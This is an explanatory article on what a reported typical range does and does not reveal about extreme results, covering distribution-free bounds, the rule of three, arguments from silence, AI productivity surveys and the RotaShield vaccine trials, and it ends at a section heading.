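# Inferring Tail Behaviour from a Reported Typical Range of Test Results

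## What a typical range states and what it leaves open

A typical range is an interval that holds most of a set of results, such as the middle 80%. Hospitals, weather services and software companies all summarise measurements this way, partly because one extreme result can change an average a lot but barely affects the range. The results outside the range form two tails, one on either side. Readers often conclude from a typical range that results far out in a tail do not occur. This is a tail claim, a statement about how often results pass some value, and a typical range alone is poor support for such claims.

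In an invented example, a company times 200 programming tasks with and without a coding assistant, and reports only that the middle 80% of speedups ranged from 1.2 to 2.5 times. A manager asks whether the assistant ever makes a task ten times faster. The reported range can't answer this, because it leaves out the 20 tasks with the largest speedups, so 2.5 is not the maximum.

The colleague has no grounds for that. The two endpoints are quantiles (a quantile is the value below which a given share of results falls), so 10% of the 200 tested tasks came in under 1.2 and 10%, or 20 tasks, came in over 2.5. All 20 might be between 2.5 and 2.6, or one might have reached 40, and the company would have published the same sentence. The 10% describes only the tasks that the company tested. In the task distribution, the whole population of tasks from which the 200 came, the share above 2.5 could be anywhere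 from about 6% to 15% because of sampling error. That uncertainty is small compared with the uncertainty about how far the results above 2.5 extend, so the arithmetic can use 10%.

### Two tails that fit the same finding

If the speed-ups follow a lognormal curve, meaning that their logarithms follow the normal bell curve, the published endpoints determine the whole curve. A lognormal curve is a natural guess when many small factors multiply together. The natural logarithms of 1.2 and 2.5 are 0.182 and 0.916, with a midpoint of 0.549. On a normal curve the 10% and 90% points lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the middle, so one standard deviation is 0.286 on the log scale. The logarithm of 10 is 2.303, about 6.1 standard deviations above the middle. The share of tasks beyond that point is about 5 in 10 billion, so a company running a million tasks a year for a thousand years would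 probably never see a speed-up of more than tenfold.

Suppose instead that the curve is the same up to 2.5 but has a Pareto tail beyond it, where the share of results above a value x falls as a power of x. With an exponent of 2, that share is 10% × (2.5/x)². Doubling the speed-up divides the share by four, so 2.5% of tasks exceed a fivefold speed-up and 0.625%, or 1 in 160, exceed a tenfold one. The company should therefore expect to see one task above tenfold in a test of this size.

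Both curves fit the published finding perfectly, but at tenfold they differ by a factor of more than 13 million. The whole difference comes from tail shape, which is how quickly results become rarer as they get more extreme. Readers can infer anything about tail shape from the middle 80% only if they add an assumption linking the two, such as the lognormal guess.

Studying its data more closely may not settle the matter for the company, because the reasoning is circular, as Taleb and Pilpel (2004) describe in *On the Unfortunate Problem of the Nonobservability of the Probability Distribution*. To know whether a sample is large enough to reveal the extremes, the company needs to know the distribution that produced it, but it learns the distribution from the sample. Taleb and Pilpel wrote about financial risk, where traders who had assumed a normal curve explained their losses as "ten sigma"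 events, ten standard deviations from the mean. They argue that the better explanation is that the traders had the wrong curve.

### Five intervals that readers confuse

A range written as "x to y" can mean several different things. Suppose the company also reports that the lowest speed-up was 0.8 (the assistant slowed that task down), the highest was 3.8, the mean was 1.80 and the standard deviation was 0.53. It could then give five intervals for the same 200 tasks.

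| Interval | In the example | What it should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Middle share of results | 1.2 to 2.5 | 80% of the tested tasks |
| Observed minimum to maximum | 0.8 to 3.8 | All 200 tested tasks |
| Confidence interval for the mean | 1.73 to 1.87 | The average speed-up across the task distribution, at 95% confidence |
| Prediction interval | 0.8 to 3.8 | The next task's speed-up, with 99% probability |
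| Tolerance interval | 0.8 to 3.8 | At least 97.6% of the task distribution, at 95% confidence |

The confidence interval for the mean is the most harmful range to misread. It describes the average speed-up, but it can be mistaken for the range of speed-ups on individual tasks. On the lognormal curve, only about one task in nine has a speed-up within the interval of 1.73 to 1.87. The interval also narrows as the company tests more tasks. With 20,000 tasks it would be about a hundredth of a unit wide, though speed-ups would vary as much as before. A reader who mistakes the interval for the spread of results will think that more testing makes extreme results disappear.

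By contrast, the range from minimum to maximum can only widen as tests accumulate. It appears three times in the table because the same two numbers can support three claims of different strength. The first is that the results of all 200 tasks fall within the range, which is true by definition. The second is that the result of one further task will fall within it, with some probability. The third, a tolerance interval, is that at least a stated share of results from the whole population of tasks falls within it, with a stated confidence that the sample was not misleading.

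Luko and Brown, in an overview of statistical intervals for the standards body ASTM International, tell users to choose an interval by its purpose and the statistic of interest. Blatman, Delage and colleagues (2017), in *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination*, give the example of engineers dismantling a nuclear plant. If the engineers want the average contamination of its walls and waste, they can use a confidence interval. If they want to know whether a single spot exceeds a critical level, they need a prediction interval, or a tolerance interval if they also want to allow for having measured only a few spots.

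The published maximum of 3.8 helps the manager by ruling out the Pareto tail with exponent 2, which would put about nine of the 200 tasks above 3.8 and has less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of putting none there. It doesn't rule out tenfold speed-ups at a rate of 1 in 160. If these come from a separate kind of task, with no results between them and the ordinary ones, a test of 200 tasks will miss them all 29% of the time.

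### What one can bound without knowing the tail

Some limits hold for every tail shape. The best known is Chebyshev's inequality: at most 1/k² of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations from its mean. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and a result that far out has a squared distance of at least k² times the variance. If more than 1/k² of the results lay that far out, they alone would push the average above the variance.

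Chebyshev's inequality allows up to 4% of results to lie five or more standard deviations from the mean, while a normal curve puts under one in a million that far out. The 4% bound can't be lowered without further assumptions, because a distribution with 96% of its results at the mean and 2% at five standard deviations on each side reaches it exactly. Ruling out such odd distributions tightens the bound. Blatman and colleagues compare versions for one tail only, and their formulas give 3.8% at five standard deviations with no assumption about shape, 1.7% if the distribution has a single peak, and 1.5% if its density also flattens out smoothly in the tail.

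They also tested how often assuming a normal distribution underestimates the tail risk. They took a strongly skewed lognormal distribution, set a threshold that exactly 5% of results exceed, and drew 5,000 small samples from which to estimate that 5%. With 10 results per sample, the normal approximation gave too low a risk in 68% of the samples, compared with 2% for the Chebyshev bound. With 30 results per sample, the normal approximation was too low in 71% of the samples and the Chebyshev bound in none. However, the Chebyshev bound greatly overestimated the risk, giving 23% even when calculated from the true mean and standard deviation.

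The inequality also needs a standard deviation, which the company's original finding did not include. One of the two curves that fit the middle 80% has a Pareto tail with exponent 2, so its variance is infinite and the inequality cannot bound its tail. A sample standard deviation is not a safe substitute, because it does not account for results the sample missed.

Counting arguments avoid this problem. Suppose the tasks are independent random draws from one population and no two results tie. Before any of them runs, each of n + 1 tasks is equally likely to produce the largest result. So the chance that the next result exceeds the largest of the first n is 1/(n + 1), whatever the distribution. With n = 200, that is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

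Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, describes the same fact in terms of the population. He calls the part of a distribution beyond the sample's largest value the hidden tail, and shows that its expected share of the distribution is about 1/n for a sample of n results, whether the tail is thick or thin. A sample therefore gives a decent idea of how often its largest value will be exceeded, but very little idea of by how much, because that depends on the shape of the tail. On the lognormal curve from the example, results above 3.8 average about 4.2, so the next record will be only modestly higher. On a Pareto tail with exponent 2, results beyond the record average twice the record, and with exponent 1.1 they average eleven times the record.

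An average chance is weaker than a guarantee, and to exclude an extreme one has to show, at a stated confidence, that its frequency lies below a stated limit. Let p be the true rate of tenfold speed-ups. The chance that n independent tests contain none is (1 − p)^n. A high p makes a clean run unlikely, so one looks for the p at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

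Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three: if an event occurs in none of n independent tests, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 200 tests without a tenfold speed-up, the limit is 1.5%, or 1 task in 67. The manager can defend this limit if the company confirms that no task reached tenfold. It is a much weaker claim than "never", and a rate of 1 in 160 is well below the limit.

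In 1941 the statistician Samuel Wilks reversed the same calculation to find how many tests are needed. The largest of n results lies above at least a share γ of the population with confidence β when 1 − γ^n ≥ β. At 95% confidence, covering 95% of results takes 59 tests, covering 99% takes 299, and covering 99.9% takes 2,995. Making the uncovered results ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as many tests. An interval from the smallest result to the largest needs more tests for the same coverage. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* gives an example in which 100 computer runs cover 95.3% of the output at 95% confidence.

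None of these numbers depends on the population's distribution, because the share of the population between two chosen ranks in a random sample follows the same beta distribution whatever the population's shape (*Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias*, 2026). According to *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026), a major limitation of this method is that ranks are whole numbers, so the actual confidence often exceeds the target and the limits are wider than they need to be.

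Nuclear engineers use the 59-test version to check computer models of reactors, and Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, complain that their colleagues misread it. The largest of 59 results varies by chance, and a second set of 59 has an even chance of producing a larger one. Pál and Makai simulated a set of 59 values from a lognormal distribution, the largest of which was about 45, and then another thousand sets of 59. The largest values of those sets ranged from 22 to 132, and 234 of them exceeded the first set's largest value. In 60 of the thousand sets, the largest value was below the true 95% point, a proportion close to the method's stated 5% failure rate.

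Pál and Makai acknowledge that the method did what it should. They object to treating 45 as a ceiling, because the procedure "does not exclude rare events". They propose testing any such procedure on a model in which 1% of states break the safety limit. By the formula above, 59 runs would have a 55% chance of finding none of those states.

### Why no sample bounds the extreme itself

The limits so far concern frequency. A short argument shows why nothing similar exists for size.

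Suppose most tasks are ordinary, with speed-ups from a distribution F that fits the 200 results, while a small share ε have speed-ups from another distribution G, which can be arbitrarily extreme. Each test has a probability of 1 − ε of drawing an ordinary task, so all n tests do so with probability (1 − ε)^n. For ε = 0.001 and n = 200, that is 82%. When this happens, the 200 results are exactly what a sample from F alone would have produced, so no calculation on them can reveal G.

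The chance of missing the extreme tasks depends only on how common they are (ε) and the sample size (n), so making them more extreme doesn't make a sample more likely to include one. If the rare tasks ran ten thousand times faster, the average speed-up over the whole population would rise from 1.8 to about 11.8, but in 82% of samples the company would still see only ordinary results, with an average near 1.8 and a narrow confidence interval around it.

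Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved a theorem about confidence intervals for the mean. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) give a modern statement in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*. Suppose results can be arbitrarily large in both directions, and a procedure uses n results to produce an interval that contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α for every distribution with a finite mean. Then, for every such distribution, the interval contains any given number y with probability at least 1 − α. The interval therefore has infinite expected length and is useless for locating the mean.

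The proof uses the mixture argument, with the size of G chosen to suit. If the true mean is 1.8 and the target y is 100, mixing in results of one million at a rate of about 1 in 10,200 raises the mean to 100. A valid 95% procedure must therefore cover 100 at least 95% of the time when the data come from the mixture. But 200 tests include one of the added results at most 2% of the time, and otherwise the data look just like data from the original distribution. So the procedure must also cover 100 at least 93% of the time on the original distribution, where the mean is 1.8. Using results larger than a million, at a correspondingly lower rate, brings the 93% as close to 95% as one likes.

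The theorem in this form allows results to be unbounded in both directions. Speed-ups cannot be negative, but that helps only to bound the mean from below. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, considers non-negative results with no other restriction, for which no useful upper confidence limit for the mean exists.

Chen's notes on the original paper list other quantities that a sample cannot bound from above. One is the variance, so estimating the standard deviation first does not make Chebyshev's inequality usable. Another is the largest result that the distribution can produce. For any formula that computes an upper bound from the data, there are distributions for which the bound is too low almost every time.

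This does not affect the rule of three or Wilks's sample sizes, because they bound how often results pass a value, and a frequency always lies between 0 and 1. Data alone can therefore bound how often the assistant beats tenfold, but not the most it can do.

### What escapes the theorem

The theorem applies only when results can be arbitrarily extreme, and many scales are bounded. If the company had scored each task from 0 to 100%, mixing in rare results could shift the average only slightly. Angelopoulos and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality for bounded results. If results lie between a and b, the sample mean plus or minus (b − a) × √(ln(2/α)/2n) contains the true mean with probability at least 1 − α, whatever the distribution. For 200 scores and 95% confidence, that is 9.6 percentage points each way. The interval is useful only if a and b are fairly close together. If we knew only that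 speed-ups lie between 0 and 120, the same formula would give 1.8 plus or minus 11.5.

Knowing how results are produced can rule out extreme values that a sample alone cannot. Taleb and Pilpel give the example of a die. Anyone can see from its six faces that it will not land on 1,000,000, without throwing it a million times. Similar reasoning may apply to the coding assistant. If every task in the population takes a programmer less than ten minutes by hand, and nobody can write a request and check the answer in under a minute, then a tenfold speed-up is impossible and the company need not test for it. If the tasks take two hours by hand, the same one-minute minimum limits the speed-up to 120-fold, which does not rule out a tenfold speed-up.

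Taleb and Pilpel also make a stronger claim, that no amount of past data lets a risk manager put a meaningful probability on a catastrophe. This goes too far for random draws from a fixed population, where, by the rule of three, 3,000 clean tests cap the rate at about 1 in 1,000. The claim is much more persuasive for markets because, as they point out, the distribution may change between collecting the data and making the decision, and the rule of three doesn't account for that.

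The remaining option is to assume something about the tail's shape. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) reviews methods for the mean with guarantees at a fixed sample size, and a large group of them assumes bounded results, a controlled variance or a condition on the tail. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022), which deals with distributions prone to extreme values, also requires a limit, set in advance, on a moment such as the variance, and cites Bahadur and Savage to explain why. Such a limit restricts how often extreme results can occur. If the company somehow knew that the mean speed-up was 1.80 and that the standard deviation across all tasks was at most 0.53, a tenfold speed-up would be more than 15 standard deviations above the mean, and by Chebyshev's inequality fewer than 1 in 230 tasks could reach it.

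The assumption about shape is hard to justify because, by the mixture argument, the 200 results cannot support it. Support has to come from physical theory or long experience with similar processes, and fitting a tail with extreme value theory also requires assumptions. Blatman and colleagues faced this problem with 21 measurements of caesium-137 on waste objects. The median was 15.4 becquerels per square centimetre and the mean was 31.45, with one outlier at 156.67. The data looked lognormal, but they judged 21 points too few to rely on that and used the inequalities instead. With no assumption about shape, their formula gives an upper bound of 22% on the share of objects exceeding 100 becquerels per square centimetre. Assuming a single peak lowers the bound to 11%.

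They accepted the single peak because they had no physical reason to think the high reading came from a second population with a different kind of contamination. That is the right sort of argument, since the mixture argument relies on a hidden second population. But having no reason to suspect one is weaker than having a reason to rule one out, and halving the bound from 22% to 11% depends on the single peak.

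## When a report's silence about extremes is evidence

The company originally reported that the middle 80% of speed-ups ranged from 1.2 to 2.5 times, and it mentioned no tenfold speed-up. The manager can't tell from the range whether one occurred, but the company's silence may be evidence that none did, because a company that had seen such a striking result might well have written about it. How much the manager can infer from the silence depends on how likely the test was to include a task with a tenfold speed-up and how likely the company was to mention it.

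### The likelihood ratio of silence

Evidence favours one hypothesis over another if it is more probable under the first than under the second. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. By Bayes's theorem, the evidence multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis against the second by this ratio.

Suppose the manager is choosing between two hypotheses: that the assistant never makes a task ten times faster, and that it does so on 1% of tasks. If it never does, an honest company has nothing to mention, so silence is certain. If it does so on 1% of tasks, silence can still come about in two ways. All 200 tasks may come from the other 99%, which has probability 0.99^200, or 0.13. Or the test may include a tenfold task that the authors leave out. Writing p for the rate of tenfold tasks, n for the number of tests and m for the chance that the authors would mention a tenfold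 result if they had one:

P(silence) = 1 − m × [1 − (1 − p)^n]

With m = 0.9, the probability of silence is 1 − 0.9 × 0.866, or 0.22, under "1% of tasks" and 1 under "never". Silence therefore counts against the 1% hypothesis by a factor of 1/0.22, or about 4.5. A manager who started at even odds should now give that hypothesis a probability of 18%. With m = 0.1, the factor is only 1.1, and the probability falls from 50% to 48%.

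| Tasks tested | Chance of including a tenfold task | Chance that the authors would mention it | Factor against the 1% hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 87% | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 87% | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 2,000 | almost 100% | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Silence is weak evidence unless the tests were likely to produce an extreme result and the authors were likely to mention it. More testing can't make up for authors who would not have mentioned the result, because the factor by which silence lowers the odds of extremes never exceeds 1/(1 − m), where m is the chance that they would have mentioned it. The rule of three assumes that someone has confirmed a count of zero, which amounts to m = 1. If m is 0.9, there is at least a 10% chance of silence whatever the rate of tenfold speed-ups, so silence can't exclude any rate at 95% confidence. To exclude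 one, the manager would need to be more than 95% sure that the authors would have mentioned such a result.

The factor also depends on the rate in question. The same silence is evidence of 4.5 to 1 against a rate of 1 in 100 but only 1.2 to 1 against a rate of 1 in 1,000, because at the lower rate 200 tasks would probably include no extreme result.

### Absence of evidence in trials and fossil digs

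Medical statisticians know that a test can be too small to detect what it was designed to find. Altman and Bland (1995) complain in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* that doctors call a trial "negative" when it finds no statistically significant difference between treatments, and then read it as showing that there is none. One of their examples compared two treatments for variceal bleeding (bleeding from swollen veins) in 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800. If the treatments had really differed by the amount considered clinically worthwhile, the trial would have had a 5% chance of a statistically significant result.

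At the usual threshold, a trial also has about a 5% chance of a significant result when the treatments don't differ at all. A non-significant result was therefore 95% likely whether or not the treatments differed, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. The investigators still concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed cure rates to differ by up to 20 percentage points. If a trial had a 90% chance of detecting the difference, a non-significant result would be 9.5 times as likely without the difference as with it. The slogan in the title therefore applies to the small trial but not to the large one. Small trials were common. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials without significant results, of which only 30% had a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments.

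The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that the slogan is never literally true of a test that could have found something. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, sets out the argument using an expedition that looks for a fossil of an intermediate form between two species. If finding the fossil would have raised the probability that the form existed, then not finding it must lower that probability at least a little. Sober takes the slogan to mean that absence of evidence is often only very weak evidence of absence. The factors of 1.1 and 1.2 in the table are examples of such weak evidence.

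Strevens accepts the argument but doubts that it helps science much. Everyone can agree that an expedition's failure to find the intermediate form is evidence against its existence, but not on how strong that evidence is, because its strength depends on guesses about how the animal lived, whether its remains would have fossilised and whether the diggers would have found them. A single fossil would show that the form existed whatever those guesses were, because a form that never existed leaves no fossils.

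The same asymmetry holds for the coding assistant. If the company reports a properly timed tenfold speed-up, "never" is false, whatever the value of m. Such a report also favours a rate of 1 in 100 over 1 in 1,000 by about 4.8 to 1 for any m, because m multiplies both probabilities and cancels. It doesn't cancel in the formula for silence, so two managers who agree on every number about the test can still disagree about whether the silence matters if one puts m at 0.9 and the other at 0.1. The chance that the test included a tenfold task can be calculated from p and n, at least for randomly drawn tasks, but a manager has to judge how likely the authors would have been to mention it.

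### Who would have spoken, and who would have heard

Historians often have to make that judgement when they infer from a writer's silence that an event didn't happen. Timothy McGrew, in a 2014 analysis of such arguments, splits it into three questions: whether the writer would have noticed the event, whether he would have recorded it if he had noticed it, and whether the record would have survived. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, gives McGrew's illustrative numbers. If the probability of a yes to each question is 0.9, silence raises the probability that the event didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If it is 0.67, so that each yes is still likely, silence raises that probability from 50% to less than 60%.

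The question about survival still applies to a modern report, though it is easy to forget because the file doesn't get lost. The manager may have read only a colleague's email about the report. If the email had a 50% chance of passing on a tenfold result that the report mentioned, the factor against the 1% hypothesis drops from 4.5 to 1.6.

Milstead applies the method to a Victorian argument with the same structure. Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the Gospels of Luke and John, because the later historian Eusebius doesn't report that Papias mentioned them. The argument now depends on two writers each noticing something, recording it and having the record survive, so there are six probabilities to multiply. At 0.95 each, the argument is still fairly strong, but at 0.6 each, it raises a 50% probability that Papias didn't know the Gospels to only about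 51%. Cassels supported his assumption that Eusebius would have reported a mention by claiming that Eusebius "never fails to enumerate" the New Testament works that earlier writers refer to. Whether or not he was right, an argument from silence needs this kind of support. The manager could similarly check whether the company's earlier reports always named the largest speed-up, in which case m is high.

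The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied the everyday version of this reasoning in *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, list his five conditions for its reliability: the person relies on a source; the source covers the subject reliably; it has had enough time to find and publish the news; the person hasn't come across the news; and the person would have come across it if the source had published it. The time condition matters for a company that is still running its test. The coverage condition is the main difficulty for the manager, because a sentence about the middle 80% doesn't cover extremes.

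People can badly misjudge coverage. In the newspaper piece *Having wrong assumptions about news coverage*, Goldberg recalls telling a friend that extreme world poverty had fallen significantly over two decades. The friend confidently denied it because he thought he would have heard. Goldberg accepts the same reasoning from a sports fan who hears no news of a trade and concludes that the team hasn't traded its star player. Reporters would cover that trade at once, but they gave the fall in poverty relatively little coverage. The friend had set m in the formula far too high.

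An author's motives also help determine m. According to *The Epistemic Weight of Silence*, silence often comes from a conflict between what a source would like its audience to believe and a constraint such as the need to be accurate. In these cases, silence suggests that the source doesn't believe what it would have liked to say. If the company sells the coding assistant, it would want to advertise a tenfold speed-up, so its silence about one is fairly good evidence that it didn't find one. Its silence about tasks that took ten times longer is much weaker evidence that there were none. The two tails of the same results can therefore need very different values of m.

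### What "typically" conveys

Suppose the company writes that speed-ups "typically" ranged from 1.2 to 2.5. Literally, this means only that most of them did, but listeners usually infer more. In Paul Grice's theory of conversation, they do so because they expect speakers to follow the maxim of quantity, which is to be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. Someone who says that "some" of the guests have left usually conveys that others are still there, because a speaker who knew that all had left would have said so. By the same reasoning, "typically" suggests that some results fell outside the range, so it is an odd basis for concluding that none did.

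What it might convey is that the exceptions aren't worth mentioning. If the manager asks "Does it ever make a task ten times faster?" and an engineer who has seen all 200 results replies "It's typically 1.2 to 2.5 times", the manager can reasonably take this as a no. The engineer knew the answer and knew that the manager wanted it, so m is high. (It would be an evasive reply if the true answer were yes.)

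The same words in a summary table convey almost nothing about extremes. Grice held that context can cancel an inference of this kind, and a fixed format does so. If the company's template asks for the 10% and 90% points, the author fills them in whatever the largest speed-up was, and may not even have seen the largest result. If the template has no room for extremes, m is zero and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The blog post *Silent Signals* compares this to a student who doesn't mention Tolstoy in a maths exam. The omission doesn't show ignorance of him, because mentioning him would take time and earn no marks.

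The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the AI model's capabilities and safety, includes a plot that leaves out the largest result of a test. The model had to make a piece of code run faster, and its best speed-up was 427-fold with experimental software around the model and 190-fold with the standard software. The plot covers only the standard software, but Anthropic gives the 427-fold figure in the text and says in the caption that the plot omits it.

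A reporting format can also make silence more informative. Anthropic writes that it runs 30 trials of every automated evaluation in this part of the card and reports the maximum score for most of them. Where it does report the maximum, m is close to 1, and a reader can infer that none of the 30 trials scored higher. Whether a 31st trial would have scored higher is again a question about sampling.

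### How people use "can" and "possible"

Authors who want to point to an extreme often write that something "can" happen or is "possible". Karl Halvor Teigen and other psychologists have studied which results people have in mind when they use such words. In a typical experiment, participants see a bar chart of how long a brand of computer battery lasted in tests, and complete a sentence such as "It is possible that the battery will last for … hours". *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) reviews this work. People tended to choose the longest duration on the chart for "possible", though only 5–10% of batteries had reached it, and the shortest for "certain". Studies of "can" and "will" also found a preference for extreme values, which didn't depend on how good participants were with numbers.

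Readers who haven't seen the chart can easily misunderstand "possible", since people typically take it to mean a chance of about 50%. In a climate change study, participants chose a sea-level rise of 45 cm as "possible" when it made up 10% of the outcomes they were shown, but then put its chance at 50%. A manager who reads that the assistant "can" make tasks ten times faster might therefore overestimate how often it does, although the author was describing the best result in the test.

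Juanchich and colleagues found that people usually don't mention extremes when they choose their own words, which makes silence about extremes less telling than these experiments might suggest. They showed 114 British residents the battery chart and a similar one for jeans that shrank in the wash, and asked them to fill in both the probability expression and the value. After the researchers excluded sentences that made no sense, only 15% of the rest contained an extreme value. Most people named the middle, most frequent one. The preference for extremes in the earlier experiments seems to come from particular words the experimenters supplied, such as "possible".

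This is some of the little direct evidence about m. The participants could see the whole distribution, including the extremes, but they usually left the extremes out when they had one sentence to write. If the company's authors behaved the same way, m would be 0.15, and their silence would lower the odds of the 1% hypothesis by a factor of only 1.15. An m of 0.15 is probably too low for a full report, because a report has room for more than one sentence and a tenfold speed-up is much more remarkable than a battery that lasts 3.5 hours. For a one-line summary, though, 0.15 seems a better guess than 0.9.

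Further experiments in the same paper suggest that a text's purpose also affects whether it mentions extremes. Participants judged predictions of extreme and middle values equally correct, but found the extreme ones more interesting and the middle ones more useful. An author helping a manager plan a budget may leave out an extreme result that a press officer would put in the headline.

### A staff survey that gave both the middle and the extremes

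The Opus 4.6 system card also contains a summary that includes the extremes, so readers have much less to guess. Anthropic asked 16 of its technical staff how much the model raised their productivity. The median estimate was 100%, meaning twice as much work, and the mean was 152%. The lowest estimate was 30% and the highest was 700%, or eight times as much work.

A reader given only the median would know that half the staff put their gain at 100% or more, but not how much more. With the mean as well, the reader could work out that the 16 estimates sum to about 2,430 percentage points. The lower eight can account for at most 800 of these, so the upper eight must average at least 204%. That average is compatible with eight people all reporting that they had roughly tripled their output, and only the stated maximum shows that somebody claimed eight times their previous output. If one person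 gave that answer, the mean of the other 15 is about 115%, so a single reply accounts for most of the gap between the mean and the median.

The maximum is still only the largest of 16 answers. If 1 in 100 employees had a larger gain, a survey of this size would include none of them 85% of the time. The choice of respondents also matters. Anthropic deliberately included people who were not heavy users of the model, and says the estimates came out lower than in its earlier surveys, which focused on heavy users.

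Nobody timed these employees with and without the model, so the 700% is an employee's estimate of the gain. It also describes a person's work as a whole. Someone who reported 30% may have finished one task ten times faster and saved no time on the rest, so the manager can't use the survey to answer the question about single tasks.

Five of the 16 respondents in the same survey first said that the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, or probably could within three months given better tools. Some of them also gave very low estimates of their own productivity gain, which are hard to reconcile with that answer. When Anthropic asked all five to clarify, each either had a different or easier standard in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic describes no similar check on the 700% estimate.

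The highest estimates in particular may be unreliable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work (METR 2026). Its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier findings that people's perceived gains from AI differ from their measured ones. An early look at respondents' public output also suggested that the highest estimates were overstated, though METR calls its reasons for scepticism tentative. A positive report therefore lacks the advantage it had in the fossil case. An animal must have existed to leave a fossil, but an employee can report an eightfold gain that never happened, and the more people a survey asks, the more likely it is that at least one will.

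## Rotavirus vaccines and the number of tests needed to exclude a rare harm

Excluding a rare event requires defining it, looking for it in enough tests and counting every occurrence. Vaccine developers do this for rare side effects, but most illnesses a vaccine might cause also occur without it. Trials of three vaccines against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea in infants, recorded the same rare bowel disorder. The first vaccine's trials were far too small to exclude it as a side effect. The developers of the other two each enrolled more than 60,000 infants, mainly because of this disorder.

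### Why RotaShield's trials could not settle the matter

The United States licensed the first of these vaccines, Wyeth's RotaShield, on 31 August 1998. In the trials before approval, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 infants in the control groups developed intussusception, in which one segment of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives these figures in *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* and notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

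The vaccinated groups held 68% of the infants. If the vaccine had no effect, each of the six cases had a 68% chance of falling in those groups, and five or six of them would do so 39% of the time. The researchers who analysed the cases in 1998 reported a "lack of an apparent association", which was a fair description of the numbers but weak evidence of safety. Five cases in 10,054 infants are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate up to about 1 in 950. (For five events, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 10.5.)

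Investigators later estimated that RotaShield's excess risk of intussusception was near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the trials would have had one extra case on average, with a 37% chance of none. Even if no vaccinated infant had developed the condition, the upper limit on the risk from the rule of three would have been 1 in 3,350. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 vaccinated infants with no cases, and in a group that large a few would probably develop intussusception even without the vaccine.

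Three of the five infants had fallen ill six or seven days after a dose, so the package insert listed intussusception as a possible reaction, and the CDC's advisory committee on vaccines asked for surveillance after approval.

RotaShield's trials were not unusually small. The safety data for most new vaccines come from about 5,000 to 10,000 people (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008, *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*). Drug developers often have fewer. ICH, in *Population Exposure* (1995), its international guideline on drugs for long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions, recommends about 1,500 people in total, with 300 to 600 treated for six months and 100 for a year. If none of the 100 has a serious reaction, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its yearly rate at 3%. If none of the 1,500 has one, the limit is 1 in 500. A programme of 1,500 people would have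 an 86% chance of including no cases of a reaction that affects 1 in 10,000.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought the rule of three to doctors' attention in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* They recommended it for "zero numerators", complication rates of 0 out of n, which are easily mistaken for a risk of zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the advice for surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a disaster can claim only that the risk is below about 6%.

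### How surveillance found the risk

After approval, doctors, manufacturers and families could report suspected side effects to a national system called VAERS. By 7 July 1999, it had received 15 reports of intussusception after RotaShield, including 11 cases within a week of a dose. The total was not alarming, because infants had received about 1.5 million doses by the start of June, and CDC estimated that 14 to 16 of those infants would develop intussusception within a week of a dose by chance alone.

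But VAERS relies on people choosing to report, so the true number could have been much higher. The timing was also suspicious, because 12 of the 15 infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, and 13 of the 15 after their first dose. But doctors may be more likely to report an illness that soon follows a vaccination, so investigators turned to hospital records, which don't depend on anyone suspecting the vaccine. At the health provider Kaiser Permanente in northern California, infants vaccinated in the previous week developed intussusception at 5.7 times the rate of unvaccinated infants, after adjustment for age. With only three cases among vaccinated infants, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota's records gave a similar rate for the week after a dose.

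CDC acknowledged none of this was conclusive, but recommended postponing the vaccine because the three sources agreed. Its advisory committee withdrew the recommendation for RotaShield on 22 October 1999, and Wyeth withdrew the vaccine the same month. A larger investigation, *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine*, found that the rate of intussusception was 29 times as high as normal in days 3 to 14 after the first dose. It estimated one extra case for every 4,670 to 9,474 vaccinated infants. Peter and Myers, summarising a 2001 workshop, gave a figure of about 1 in 10,000.

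### Two trials designed around one harm

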